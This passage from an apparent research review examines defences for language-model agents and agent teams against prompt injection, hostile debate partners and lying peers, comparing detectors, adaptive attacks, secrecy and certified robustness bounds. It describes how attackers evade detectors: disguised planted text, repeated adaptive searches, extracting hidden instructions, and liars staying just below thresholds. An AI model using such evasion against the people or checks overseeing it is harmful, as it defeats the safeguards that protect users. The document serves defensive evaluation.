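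The guard also did better elsewhere when it was given the number of attackers. In the random network, attacks succeeded 34.0% of the time when it could flag only two agents and 26.7% when it could flag three, apparently on the same questions, since the undefended rates are identical. Another version flagged every agent above a fixed score, so it didn't need the number of attackers. It did about as well in chains and trees, but memory attacks in the star succeeded 15.7% of the time against it, compared with 9.3% against the version that always flagged three.

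INFA-Guard's main experiments include no attacker that knows about the guard. The threat models for AcMAS and SAIGuard specify which agents or messages an attacker can corrupt, but not what the attacker knows about the detector. Xu and colleagues emphasise "stealthy" attacks, by which they mean attacks whose text looks harmless. Such attacks are hard to detect for a guard that reads text. To evade AcMAS, an attack would have to keep the model's activations close to normal, which is a different and possibly harder task.

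### Text that resembles its subject

*Blind Spots in the Guard* (Pai, 2026) comes closest to testing a cautious adversary. Pai gave language-model agents 45 tasks in finance, law and general knowledge, and planted text in the documents they had to read. Some of the planted text consisted of stock commands, openly addressed to the agent. The rest had the same aims but resembled the document around it. The attacker had seen the document but knew nothing about the detector, and didn't adjust the text in response to the detector's verdicts.

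The detector was a language model given a few examples of plain commands and clean documents. The table shows how often it flagged the planted text and how often a single agent obeyed that text.

| | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Detector flags plain text | 93.8% | 100% |
| Detector flags disguised text | 9.7% | 55.6% |
| Agent obeys plain text | 18.9% | 55.4% |
| Agent obeys disguised text | 11.8% | 65.9% |

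The detector also rated nearly all the disguised texts it missed as clean with high confidence, so passing only doubtful cases to a human would not have helped. Llama Guard 3, a widely available safety classifier, flagged 11.1% of the plain texts and none of the disguised ones. However, it is designed to detect harmful content such as violence, not planted instructions, and Pai tested it on substitutes for the original disguised texts.

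Disguising the attack made it less effective against the Llama agent, as one would expect if an attacker has to weaken the message to avoid detection. Against the Gemini agent, the disguised text worked better than the plain text even without a detector. That is possible because the plain commands were stock phrases and not the most effective text available.

Combining the rows gives an estimate of how much the detector helps, assuming that the system discards whatever the detector flags and that a text's chance of being flagged doesn't depend on whether the agent would have obeyed it. Plain text would then get through and work 1.2% of the time against Llama and never against Gemini, while disguised text would do so 10.7% of the time against Llama and 29.3% against Gemini. Without a detector, the better of the two attacks works 18.9% of the time against Llama and 65.9% against Gemini. The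 detector would therefore reduce the attacker's best success rate by a little under half against Llama and a little over half against Gemini, but a test with plain text alone would suggest that it stops almost every attack.

Adding three disguised examples to the detector's instructions raised its detection of disguised text from 54.8% to 90.4% for Gemini but only from 11.1% to 19.4% for Llama. The new examples were of the same kind as the attack, and the attacker had no chance to respond to them.

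Pai also had three agents debate each task over three rounds. Debate made Gemini more robust, multiplying the success rate by 0.76 for plain text and 0.63 for disguised text. With Llama it made the attacks much more successful, by a factor of 3.4 for plain text and 9.9 for disguised text. (The abstract attributes the larger factor to plain text, but the results table and the discussion give it for disguised text.)

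The factor of 9.9 can't be relative to the 11.8% success rate for a single Llama agent, because that would give more than 100%. Pai must have used a different starting rate, which the paper doesn't report. Pai suggests that the agents conform to one another and pass on text they can't recognise as hostile, but this explanation is doubtful. When only one Llama agent read the planted text, none of the others adopted its position. Among the Gemini agents, which resisted the attack better as a group, 28.2% did. The experiment suggests that debate can help one model and harm another, but the size and cause of the harm remain uncertain.

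### Honest and dishonest partners in a debate

Debate is supposed to let agents correct each other's mistakes, especially if they run on different models and so make different mistakes. In *Heterogeneous LLM Debate Under Adversarial Peers*, Nilayam, Ramanna and colleagues (2026) started with three copies of one model and replaced one with a different model, which either tried to answer correctly or argued for a wrong answer chosen in advance. They measured how much the group gained from the honest replacement and lost from the hostile one.

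Their main measure is the harmful-revision rate, which is how often the new answer is wrong when an honest agent changes its answer after the first exchange.

| Original agents and task | Three copies | Honest newcomer | Hostile newcomer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B, hard mathematics | 89.1% | 35.2% | 90.0% |
| GPT-4.1, hard mathematics | 73.6% | 58.8% | 75.7% |
| A small Llama model, school mathematics | 84.0% | 74.9% | 86.8% |

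A hostile newcomer raises this rate by only 0.9 points for the larger Llama model, but those agents already changed their answers for the worse nine times out of ten, so the rate had little room to rise. The effect is clearer in the honest agents' accuracy at the end of the debate, which was 42% with three copies, 71% with an honest newcomer and 22% with a hostile one.

The choice of measure affects whether a stranger is worth admitting. Nilayam and colleagues point out that a newcomer helps on average as long as the probability that it is hostile stays below

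$$q^* = \frac{\text{gain from an honest newcomer}}{\text{gain from an honest newcomer} + \text{loss from a hostile one}}$$

For the larger Llama model, the limit based on the harmful-revision rate is 98%, which would justify admitting almost any agent. The limit based on final accuracy is 29/(29 + 20), or 59%, which is still high but concerns only the average result.

The researchers also looked at groups that already contained a liar. They counted how often at least one honest agent ended up wrong on problems that all the honest agents had right at the start. With the larger Llama model, this happened in 13.6% of cases in an honest group and in 30.8% when one of the three copies was hostile. With the liar still present, replacing one of the two honest copies with a different honest model lowered the rate to 6.1%. On a set of science problems with GPT-4.1, the corresponding rates were 0.4%,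 7.3% and 2.6%.

This suggests that a mixture of models can serve as a defence. However, the count for the mixed group includes the new model's own answers, so some of the improvement may come from the new model being better at mathematics than the copy it replaced. That would lower the rate even if the new model did nothing to protect its partner.

The hostile agent in these debates is also naive. It follows the same fixed instructions whichever group it joins, and no detector examines what it writes. An adversary that knew which other models were present could choose errors that all of them tend to make, and Nilayam and colleagues' results don't show how well a mixed group would resist such an attack.

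### What each safeguard must see and trust

Yang and colleagues propose asking the same questions of every defence, including what it can observe, when it can intervene, and which parts of the system it has to trust. A defence can't reliably detect what happens outside its view, and errors or gaps in the records it receives limit how well it works. Their review covers BlindGuard, INFA-Guard and SAIGuard, and the same questions apply to AcMAS. The answers in the table follow from how each defence works.

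| Safeguard | What it must see | What it must trust |
|---|---|---|
| BlindGuard | Every agent's answers and who reads whom | Honest agents give similar answers and outnumber the liars |
| INFA-Guard | All answers and messages, round by round | Future attacks resemble the labelled ones, and the agent it copies is honest |
| AcMAS | The activations of every agent's model | The activations are genuine, and the normal runs contained no attack |
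| SAIGuard | Every message before delivery, and each agent's role, memory and history | No message bypasses it, and its simulation predicts real effects well enough |

AcMAS has the most demanding requirement, because it needs access to the agents' activations. A team's owner can read the activations of agents running on their own machines, and an attacker who has only tricked such an agent can't falsify them directly. But if the agent belongs to somebody else, its operator can refuse to share the activations or send false ones. AcMAS is therefore better suited to a trusted agent that has read something harmful than to a hostile agent from outside.

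In teams that work in rounds, AcMAS also updates its reference for normal behaviour. Each round, the reference keeps 70% of its old value and takes 30% from the agents that have just passed the check. After five rounds, only 17% of the original reference remains. Xu and colleagues chose the slow update partly to limit the influence of bad agents that pass the check. A liar that always stayed just below the threshold might still shift the reference gradually, much as a liar can build up trust in a reputation system.

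INFA-Guard's repairs could backfire in a similar way. If a liar looked like the least suspicious agent in the team, the guard would replace the agents it had removed with copies of the liar, including its memory and tools, which would increase the liar's influence. Nobody has shown in these experiments that a liar can do this, but an evaluation with an informed adversary should check for it.

The timing of safeguards also matters. BlindGuard and INFA-Guard act after an agent has answered, which may be too late if the agent has already used a tool to send private data elsewhere. SAIGuard acts before a message is delivered, so it avoids some of that damage. Yang and colleagues add that removing a liar doesn't undo its effects once other agents have stored its claims or acted on them. They also found that researchers test recovery less directly than prevention.

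A more basic problem is that a harmful message can be true. The review describes attacks in which every report is true but the choice of which reports to share leads the group to a wrong conclusion. A guard that looks for odd statements would miss these attacks. A designer can reduce the risk without having to detect the deception, by limiting what any message can cause.

Yang and colleagues also audited 44 works that evaluate the security of these teams. Membership was fixed in 42 of them, so a caught liar couldn't leave and come back under a new name. The audit records where each attacker sits in the system and what the researchers measured, but not whether the attacker knew about the defence, so we can't tell from it how many of the published safeguards have been tested against an adversary that knew about them.

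## What happens when attackers can study the defence, and does secrecy help?

Researchers have attacked the defences of single language-model agents much harder than they have attacked those of agent teams. Most of these tests use prompt injection, where the attacker plants instructions in a document or web page that the agent reads while working for its user. The attack succeeds if the agent carries out those instructions.

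*PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of adaptive attacker. "Defense-adaptive" attackers know the defence's design, while "iterative-adaptive" attackers learn from repeated attempts. Secrecy can hide the design, but it doesn't stop attackers from learning by trial and error.

### Twelve published defences

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 published defences, most of which had near-zero attack success rates in their original evaluations. Ten are meant to stop planted instructions, and the other two are meant to stop jailbreaking, in which users get harmful answers out of a model.

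For each defence, the researchers chose the attack they thought most likely to work. Some of their automated attackers had access only to the system's output, while others also had access to a detector's confidence or the probabilities the model assigned to its words. One received the section of each paper that explained the defence. The main automated search could make up to 800 attempts at each task, though it usually stopped improving after 100 to 200. Human contestants also attacked many of the defences.

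| Type of defence | What it does | Defences tested | Success of the adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Adds reminders or markers to the model's input | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO | 95% or more |
| Training | Trains the model on examples of attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ, MetaSecAlign | 96% to 100% |
| Filtering | Has a separate model flag suspicious text | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor, PIGuard | 71% for PIGuard, 90% or more for the others |
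| Hidden test | Checks secretly whether a text changes the model's behaviour | MELON, Data Sentinel | 95% for MELON; over 80% accuracy on the attacker's own task for Data Sentinel |

These figures show that the earlier tests were far too easy. Nasr and colleagues also ran their search against undefended agents on AgentDojo, a collection of simulated office and travel tasks. The stock attack in the next table is a static attack that comes with AgentDojo.

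| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro: ordinary tasks completed | Gemini: stock attack | Gemini: search | Gemini: median attempts until success | GPT-5 Mini: search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% | 13 | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 75% | 28% | 99% | 14 | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 73% | 21% | 95% | 14 | 69% |
| PromptGuard | 72% | 26% | 94% | 21 | 75% |
| Model Armor | 59% | 28% | 90% | 22 | 56% |
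| Protect AI | 39% | 15% | 90% | 30 | 81% |
| PIGuard | 39% | 0% | 71% | 46 | 49% |
| MELON | 58% | 0% | 89% | 20 | 71% |

Without a defence, GPT-5 Mini resisted the stock attack every time, but the search succeeded 75% of the time. A designer who relied on the stock attack would have learned nothing about whether a defence was needed or worked.

Some of the defences helped against the search. PIGuard lowered its success rate from 100% to 71% on Gemini and from 75% to 49% on GPT-5 Mini, but Gemini then completed only 39% of its ordinary tasks. Spotlighting lowered the rate on GPT-5 Mini to 47% without that drawback. Nasr and colleagues conclude that prompting defences add no robustness, which fits the other models better than GPT-5 Mini. They expect a larger search budget would break GPT-5 Mini too. They ran the search only once per task, although its results vary a lot between runs. Each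 attack figure is based on about 80 tasks, so differences of about ten points mean little.

The choice of defences to test also matters. Nasr and colleagues left out designs that fix the agent's plan before it reads any outside text, because attacks on those designs were bound to fail in most of the chosen tasks.

A later training defence did better than the three in the table. He and colleagues trained agents on attacks generated against them, and rewarded the attack generator for finding new strategies. On AgentDojo, attackers allowed repeated attempts succeeded 0% to 10% of the time against the three models tested. Performance on ordinary tasks stayed close to that of the undefended agents. One of the test attacks was a genetic search like the one Nasr and colleagues used.

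He and colleagues also found that a more successful attacker isn't always better to train against. During training, one older attack generator succeeded 69% of the time and another 33%. Afterwards, the agent trained against the stronger generator was fooled 47.5% of the time, compared with 27.5% for the agent trained against the weaker one. The stronger generator had mostly repeated a few strategies. Yuan and colleagues likewise found that variety among training attackers mattered for teams that exchange numbers. However, He and colleagues tested their own defence, which may not be enough, since the consistency check CAD withstood its designers' informed attacker but failed against one built by others.

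### Optimised attacks and adapted attacks

In *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025) measured how much an attacker gains by adapting an optimised attack to the defence. Their attacker had full access to the agent and the defence. Using 100 test cases, they tested eight defences on an agent built on Vicuna-7B and six of those defences on an agent built on Llama3-8B. Both models are small.

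Plain planted instructions succeeded 56% of the time against the undefended Vicuna agent and 9% against the Llama agent. The defences mostly lowered these rates, and the best one cut Vicuna's to 12%. When Zhan and colleagues adapted the attack to each defence, it succeeded more than half the time in every case. The 56% and 9% come from plain instructions, not from the best attack on an undefended agent, so the higher rates don't mean the defences backfired.

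Zhan and colleagues also tested two of the defences against the kind of attack a naive adversary would send, one they had optimised against the undefended agent.

| Defence | Agent | Optimised without the defence | Adapted to the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter for unnatural text | Vicuna | 24% | 76% |
| Filter for unnatural text | Llama | 22% | 61% |
| Paraphrasing of outside text | Vicuna | 53% | 79% |
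| Paraphrasing of outside text | Llama | 8% | 54% |

Attackers gained 26 to 52 points by adapting. Detectors that caught many plain attacks missed nearly all the adapted ones. One detector flagged 61% of the plain attacks on each agent, but only 1% of the adapted attacks on Vicuna and 10% of those on Llama. The attack adapted to a given defence was usually the most effective against it, so an attacker who prepared for the wrong defence lost some of the benefit. Zhan and colleagues tested each defence separately and didn't measure its effect on ordinary tasks.

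### What carries over to a team

The results for detectors probably also apply to filters that check agents' messages one at a time, because the problem is much the same whether a text comes from a web page or from another agent. Teams may even be harder to protect in one respect, because agents often have to act on one another's requests, whereas they have little reason to obey commands on a web page. Designers therefore can't simply train agents in a team to ignore instructions.

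The success rates above 90% are much weaker evidence about filters that compare agents with one another, because those filters can also draw on honest agents' reports. The attackers in these tests had to make only one agent take one action, while a liar who wants to change a team's majority answer may have to convince several agents, all of whom are also hearing from honest ones. The attackers could also fail hundreds of times without consequences, whereas a team can expel a member after a few bad messages.

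*When Embedding-Based Defenses Fail* (2026) provides some direct evidence about teams. It reports that liars who adapt can get past safeguards of the same type as BlindGuard, and finds that intervening in the early rounds of a discussion is critical.

*AgentSys* (2026) restricts what agents can send instead of trying to recognise bad messages. An agent that has read outside text may pass on only structured data in a fixed format. On AgentDojo with GPT-4o-mini, attacks succeeded 30.66% of the time without the defence and 0.78% with it. With the defence in place, the rate was 1.43% for attacks written with knowledge of it and 2.06% for an automated attacker that refined its text after each failure. The automated attacker used an existing general-purpose method, so a stronger search might do better. However, the fixed format leaves any attacker fewer messages to try.

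### How long an attacker stays ignorant

*Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026) measured how much an attacker gains from repeated attempts. In each of its 21 scenarios, one language model, the defender, does a job such as reviewing expenses or answering support tickets. Another model, the attacker, tries to make it break a rule, for instance by revealing a password. The attacker gets up to 15 attempts and sees the defender's reply and some scoring feedback after each one. The defender treats every attempt as a new conversation.

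The table shows how often each defender had failed after a given number of attempts. Each column covers 315 contests.

| Attempts allowed | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 1.0% |
| 3 | 3.8% | 2.2% | 5.1% |
| 5 | 4.1% | 3.8% | 7.3% |
| 10 | 7.3% | 6.7% | 13.0% |
| 15 | 7.9% | 9.5% | 16.8% |

A test that stopped after one attempt would have found almost no weaknesses. The rates were still rising after 15 attempts, the limit Jain and colleagues set to save computing time.

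Most of the increase seems to come from learning rather than repetition alone. In a smaller test on three scenarios, attackers who could see their earlier attempts and the replies won 13 of 36 contests, while attackers with the same number of attempts but no memory of them won none.

When the defender could see the earlier attempts, the attacker's success rate fell from 57.4% to 31.5%. It fell to 14.8% when the researchers also told the attacker that it was in one continuing conversation. But those instructions may have made the attacker less effective in general, since they also cut its success rate against a defender with no memory to 3.7%. Agents in a team usually remember what their partners said, so trial and error may work less well against them than against the defenders in the main experiment.

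A simple defence can still help against an attacker who learns. Jain and colleagues added one paragraph in which they told the defender to distrust late additions that contradict the original material. This lowered the attacker's success rate across six scenarios from 40.7% to 25.9%. It stopped every attack in two scenarios that relied on false claims of authority but made no difference in the one about a leaked password.

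Defences have done worse in other tests. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that every defence which relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed against an attacker that learned from each round of replies.

### Hiding the design

Nasr and colleagues used Llama 3.3 70B to test MELON against the same search with and without knowledge of the defence. The search succeeded 76% of the time without any information about MELON and 95% of the time with the paper and the implementation. It always succeeded against the undefended model. Secrecy therefore gave some protection, but an attacker with enough attempts could usually succeed without knowing that MELON existed.

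The protection secrecy gives tends to shrink over time. In *A Dynamic-Adversarial Mining Approach to the Security of Machine Learning* (2018), an attacker who saw only whether a hidden system accepted or rejected each sample could learn enough to closely imitate legitimate samples.

Designs also leak. Many defences for language models consist partly of hidden instructions, and *Just Ask* (2026) shows that attackers can get models to reveal much of them. The study scored how similar in meaning the extracted text was to the real instructions, rather than the share of the text recovered. Across four leading models, the average score was 0.719 without a defence and 0.587 when the model had a full description of the attacks to watch for.

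An attacker can also practise on a similar system. Jain and colleagues replayed 62 successful series of attack messages, which worked again 67% of the time on the model that had originally failed and 12% of the time on the other two. Transfer varied widely between models. Attacks developed against GPT-5.4 worked on Gemini in 26 of 36 trials, while those developed against Gemini worked on GPT-5.4 in only 6 of 114. A designer therefore can't rely on the low average to conclude that attacks developed on other systems will fail on theirs. Some defences are even easier to practise against. For example, anyone can download the Protect AI detector and test attacks on it privately.

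### Secret keys and random choices

Kerckhoffs's principle allows the key to be secret, and a leaked key is much easier to replace than a leaked design. A designer can also calculate how hard a random key is to guess, but not how long an attacker will take to work out a design.

A secret key protects a system only if an attack can't succeed without knowing it. Data Sentinel asks a model to repeat a secret key while ignoring the text under test. If the model fails to repeat the key, the text has probably taken control of the model. The attack by Nasr and colleagues changed what the model did with its real task but left it able to repeat the key, so replacing the key would not have stopped them. But they used how readily the model repeated the key to guide their attack, and an outsider might not get that feedback.

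Random choice is another kind of replaceable secret, but it can help either side. In an invented example, a filter stops nine out of ten lies. If the filter is fixed, it either always stops a particular lie or never does. If it is random, it stops every lie with a probability of 90% at each attempt. An attacker with only one lie has a 10% chance of ever getting it past the fixed filter. Against the random filter, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts is

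$$1 - 0.9^{10} \approx 65\%$$

After a success, the random filter becomes the better one. A lie that has passed the fixed filter will pass every time, but the random filter will still stop it nine times out of ten. Random choice is therefore a poor defence where one success is enough, as with a large payment, and a better one where harm builds up over many messages. (An attacker who can write ten unrelated lies also has about a 65% chance against the fixed filter.)

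Researchers disagree about whether randomness makes a defence more secure. *Using Randomness to Improve Robustness of Machine-Learning Models Against Evasion Attacks* (Yang, 2018) reports that adding randomness to both the training and the use of a model made spam filtering and intrusion detection more robust. *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) argues that randomness can make a defence less secure than a fixed version, and advises designers of defences against white-box attackers to avoid it where possible.

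The example assumes that the attacker can keep trying without penalty, but a team can penalise failed lies. When randomly chosen answers count towards an agent's reputation, as in *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors*, every further lie risks detection and a loss of reputation. Random checks are therefore most useful when the penalty for being caught is severe and an expelled agent can't return under a new name.

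### What a white-box test proves

Designers often test against a white-box attacker because a defence that survives one should also survive attackers who know less. This reasoning has a gap. Let $s^*$ be the highest success rate that any attack could achieve with a given level of knowledge, and $\hat{s}$ the rate that a particular test found. Then

$$s^*_{\text{outsider}} \le s^*_{\text{white-box}} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \hat{s}_{\text{white-box}} \le s^*_{\text{white-box}}$$

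An outsider's best attack can't beat the best white-box attack, since a white-box attacker could ignore its extra knowledge and use the same attack. But the tester may not have found the best white-box attack, and if the search was weak, $\hat{s}_{\text{white-box}}$ can be far below what an outsider could achieve. The test result bounds what weaker attackers can do only if the search came close to the best possible attack.

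Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, show how much more often attacks can succeed when they account for the defence. They used jailbreaks to attack a model protected by a filter for unnatural text. Attacks optimised against the whole defended system succeeded 88% of the time, and 99.3% of the time with five times as many steps. Attacks optimised against the model alone succeeded only 8% of the time. A small mismatch in how the software split text into units lowered the 88% rate to 9.3%, so a careless tester with complete access could have reported that the defence stopped more than nine attacks in ten.

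Randomness makes this problem worse. Chen and colleagues' attack reduced nearly all the fixed defences to about 0% robustness, but models with randomised defences still refused 62% to 88% of harmful requests. The researchers don't believe those defences are that strong. They think randomness hides successful attacks from the search, and they recommend a mathematical guarantee as a check. Lucas and colleagues make the related point that fixed defences are easier to evaluate.

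People can also beat an automated search that knows more than they do. Nasr and colleagues compared their search with human contestants, who didn't know whether a defence was in place, in 29 scenarios. The search succeeded in 69% of them, and at least one contestant succeeded in every one. The comparison favours the contestants as a group, since many people tried each scenario while the search ran once, but the best individual who attempted all 29 still succeeded in 75%.

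The choice of attacker matters in automated tests too. In Jain and colleagues' contests, Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 14% to 21% of its attacks, depending on the defender, while GPT-5.4 succeeded in 3% to 7%. The pooled results of three attackers contained 1.7 to 2.2 times as many distinct successful messages as the best single attacker's results, but came from three times as many contests.

A successful white-box attack proves that a defence can fail, but the defence may still be useful. Chen and colleagues note that attackers in practice usually have less information, and Nasr and colleagues still recommend detectors as a limited measure against unsophisticated attacks.

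### How often do real attackers adapt?

Nasr and colleagues ran a contest with $20,000 in prizes, and more than 500 people took part. Participants could watch the agent's reasoning and actions and revise their text as often as they liked. At least one participant beat each challenge, but most submissions failed. For example, the defence MELON lowered the success rate per submission on one version of Gemini 2.5 Pro from 11.1% to 0.4%, and it lowered the rate on five of the six models tested. A defence can stop nearly every attempt and still fail against the most persistent or skilful attacker.

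On five of six models, a larger share of submissions succeeded with PromptGuard than without a defence. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, the success rate was 23.8% with PromptGuard and 9.3% without a defence. PromptGuard may not have caused these increases, because contestants chose how often to attempt each challenge and may have reused text that had already worked on the undefended version.

In March and April 2026, Jain and colleagues held a contest between 21 attacker programs and 20 defender programs, which teams submitted and which all ran on the same model. Each attacker had up to ten attempts. Attackers won about 20% of the final contests, ranging from 5.7% against the best defender to 32.2% against the worst, so the design of a defence mattered a great deal even against attackers who could learn. One team's defender failed only 8.5% of the time, and that team's programs handled 97.8% of ordinary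 requests well at the first attempt.

Contests reward persistence, so they can't show how many attackers would persist without a prize. None of these studies counts attacks on systems in everyday use. Estimating how often real attackers adapt would require incident records that show how many attempts each attacker made, whether it changed its approach and what it knew about the defence. Without such records, any figure for the share of informed attackers is a guess. Designers have more control over how many attempts an attacker gets and how much it learns from each.

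## Which defences hold whatever the adversary knows, and what do they cost?

Secrecy only delays a persistent attacker, so a designer may want a defence that keeps the harm within known bounds even when the attacker knows how it works. For agents that exchange numbers, such a defence usually depends on the number of liars staying below some limit. For language-model agents, it restricts what a message can make the receiver do, however convincing the message is.

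### Deciding from many small groups of messages

Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2022), in *Certifiably Robust Policy Learning against Adversarial Communication in Multi-agent Systems*, gave a certified guarantee for trained agents that communicate. In their method, the message-ablation ensemble, the receiver forms every possible group of $k$ messages, works out what it would do if it had received only that group, and combines the answers. It takes the action with the most votes if it is choosing from a list, or the median of each number if its action consists of numbers, such as an acceleration in two directions.

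Suppose a receiver gets five messages, one of them false, and considers them in pairs. The false message appears in four of the ten possible pairs, so the other six can outvote them. If the receiver used groups of three instead, the false message would appear in six of the ten possible groups, and the four groups without it would no longer be a majority.

In general, a team has $N$ agents and up to $C$ of the messages that reach the receiver are false. The share of groups that contain no lie is

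$$\frac{\binom{N-1-C}{k}}{\binom{N-1}{k}}$$

When actions consist of numbers, the theorem requires more than half of the groups to be free of lies. Each number in the final action then lies between the lowest and highest values from the lie-free groups, because a median can't fall outside the range of a majority. The proof makes no assumption about what the lies contain or how the liar chose them, so the guarantee covers both naive and fully informed adversaries.

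When the receiver chooses from a list, the winning action needs more votes than there are groups containing a lie. If $u_{\max}$ is its number of votes, the condition is

$$u_{\max} > \binom{N-1}{k} - \binom{N-1-C}{k}$$

At least one group with no lies must then have voted for the winning action, so the receiver could have chosen it from honest messages alone. The receiver can check this condition each time it acts, as long as its assumption about $C$ is right.

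### How large the groups can be

With 30 agents and three liars, the receiver gets 29 messages, of which 26 are honest. Of the 118,755 possible groups of five messages, 65,780 contain no lie, a share of 0.554. With groups of six, the share is 230,230 out of 475,020, or 0.485, which is below half, so the group size $k$ can be at most 5.

The next table applies the same formula to other group sizes. Its last column shows how many groups contain any one sender's message.

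| Messages per group | Lie-free groups, three liars | Lie-free groups, four liars | Groups containing a given message |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 86% | 3% |
| 4 | 63% | 53% | 14% |
| 5 | 55% | 45% | 17% |
| 6 | 48% | 37% | 21% |
| 8 | 36% | 25% | 28% |

A designer who chose groups of five to protect against three liars would lose the guarantee if a fourth appeared, while groups of four would still work. With one message per group, the condition holds for up to 14 liars, the most that still leaves a majority of honest messages.

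Sun and colleagues suggest identifying some liars first so that the groups can be larger. Once one of the three liars is removed, 28 messages remain, two of them false, and $k$ can rise to 8, with 50.3% of groups free of lies. To find suspects, the receiver works out which action it would take based on each message alone and looks for messages that lead to actions far from the median. In a small test with two liars and six honest agents, the liars stood out clearly.

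This detection step is not guaranteed to work. If it removes an honest agent by mistake, three liars remain among 28 messages, and only 35% of groups of eight are free of lies. An informed liar could also avoid detection by keeping its suggestions close to the median. With larger groups, the defence therefore depends again on what the adversary knows.

### What small groups cost

The method can't distinguish three liars from three honest agents who know something the others don't. With groups of five, only 45% of the groups contain at least one of any three given messages. Three senders therefore can't move the median outside the range that the other 26 would suggest, even if they are the only ones warning the receiver of a real danger.

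Sun and colleagues found that smaller groups lowered performance when there was no attack, because each decision drew on less information. Yu and colleagues tested the method independently in teams of five and reported poor performance without an attack, which they attributed to losing information that only one agent has. In one of their tasks, each agent alone knows where its treasure is, but only its teammates can collect it, so a receiver that follows the consensus will tend to miss the message it needs.

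Those teams were also too small to benefit much. With five agents and one liar, the receiver gets four messages, and exactly half of the pairs contain the lie, so it must consider one message at a time. The attackers also altered each message with a fixed probability, so nothing limited the number of lies. At a probability of 0.3, at least two of the four messages are false 35% of the time, and the theorem does not allow for two false messages out of four at any group size.

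The method did better where many agents had overlapping information. Sun and colleagues tested it on a team of nine looking for food and a team of ten managing stocks of goods, using groups of two, the largest size allowed for two liars. With one or two liars trained to minimise the receiver's reward, that reward stayed close to its level without an attack. Undefended teams and teams trained against liars sometimes did worse than an agent that received no messages.

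The team with the ensemble still outperformed the others when it faced three liars, one more than the guarantee covered. In a third task, recognising handwritten digits, it remained accurate when six of eight messages were random. Exceeding the limit did not cause the sudden collapse seen with Mitchell and colleagues' filter. Beyond the limit, though, the evidence covers only the attacks tested, and a better liar might do much more harm.

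Even within the limit, the guarantee can be weak. If honest groups recommend driving at 40 or 50 miles an hour, anything in between is probably safe. But if some recommend passing an obstacle on the left and others on the right, the median might be a path straight into it. For actions chosen from a list, the vote condition is also hard to meet. With groups of five and three liars, it is guaranteed only if about 81% of the lie-free groups agree on one action.

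The guarantees for the total reward are weaker still. For a list of actions, the reward can't fall below the worst result that the receiver could have got from randomly chosen honest groups, provided that the vote condition holds at every step. That worst result could be far below the average. For actions made of numbers, the possible loss compared with the reward without an attack is at most

$$\frac{\epsilon_R + \gamma V_{\max}\epsilon_P}{1-\gamma}$$

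Here $\epsilon_R$ and $\epsilon_P$ measure how much the immediate reward and the next situation can differ between actions in the honest range. $V_{\max}$ is the largest possible total reward, and $\gamma$ is the weight of each step relative to the one before. If $\gamma$ is 0.99 and $\epsilon_P$ is 0.01, the bound allows a loss of 99% of $V_{\max}$, so in a long task it may rule out almost no losses.

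The method also takes a lot of computing, since groups of five in a team of 30 require 118,755 evaluations per decision. The receiver can use a random sample of groups instead, but the guarantee then holds only with some probability. With 1,001 groups, the chance that most of them are free of lies is about 99.97% for one decision. The chance that this is true for all of 200 independent decisions is about 94%.

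### Reaching agreement in a network

Agents sometimes need to agree on one value, such as the height at which a group of drones should fly. In a simple method, each agent repeatedly averages its value with its neighbours'. One adversarial agent that never changes its value can make all the others converge on that value.

*Robustness of Complex Networks with Implications for Consensus and Contagion* (Zhang, Fata and Sundaram, 2012) describes a rule in which each agent discards the $F$ highest and $F$ lowest values it receives and averages the rest. If no honest agent has more than $F$ lying neighbours and the network has enough links of the right kind, all honest agents approach the same value, which lies within the range of their starting values. This holds even if the liars know the rule and everyone's values and work together.

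Many links alone do not guarantee agreement. Suppose ten agents form two groups of five, with each agent linked to everyone in its own group and to one partner in the other. One group starts at 0 and the other at 10. If $F$ is 1, each agent always discards its partner's value as the highest or lowest, so the groups never agree, even though every agent is honest and has five neighbours.

The theorem therefore requires the network to be $(2F+1)$-robust. A network is $r$-robust if, for any two separate groups of agents, at least one group has a member with $r$ or more neighbours outside it. That member then receives enough outside information for some of it to survive the trimming. The network of ten is only 1-robust, but it would need to be 3-robust for the theorem to cover even one liar.

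These requirements mean that the rule needs many agents and links. A network of $n$ agents can be at most $\lceil n/2 \rceil$-robust, and each agent in an $r$-robust network has at least $r$ neighbours. To allow for three lying neighbours, a team needs at least 13 agents, each with at least seven links. In *Minimal Construction of Graphs with Maximum Robustness*, Lee and Panagou (2025) look for the networks that achieve this maximum robustness with the fewest links, because links use energy and bandwidth and may exceed the agents' range. No known method efficiently checks the robustness of every large network.

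The number of liars the theorem covers also depends on whether they can tell different agents different things. In a team of 30 where every agent is linked to every other, it covers up to seven liars if they can, and up to 14 if each liar has to send everyone the same value. A radio broadcast that all agents can hear might enforce that restriction, but private messages wouldn't.

Other methods need fewer links than the trimming rule. According to *A Survey of Graph-Theoretic Approaches for Analyzing the Resilience of Networked Control* (2022), agreement is possible in principle when fewer than a third of the agents lie and the number of liars is below half the network's connectivity, which is the smallest number of agents whose removal would split the network. But these methods typically require every agent to know the layout of the whole network, while the trimming rule requires each agent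 to know only its own neighbours. The survey describes the rule's stronger condition on links as the trade-off for that simplicity.

The designer must also know $F$, or at least an upper limit on it, which *Resilient Consensus with Multi-hop Communication* (2022) lists as a basic assumption of trimming methods. If the limit is too low, liars can pull every honest agent to a false value. For example, if two liars in a fully linked team keep sending 100 while everyone else trims one value at each end, one false value survives every round and all the honest agents gradually move to 100.

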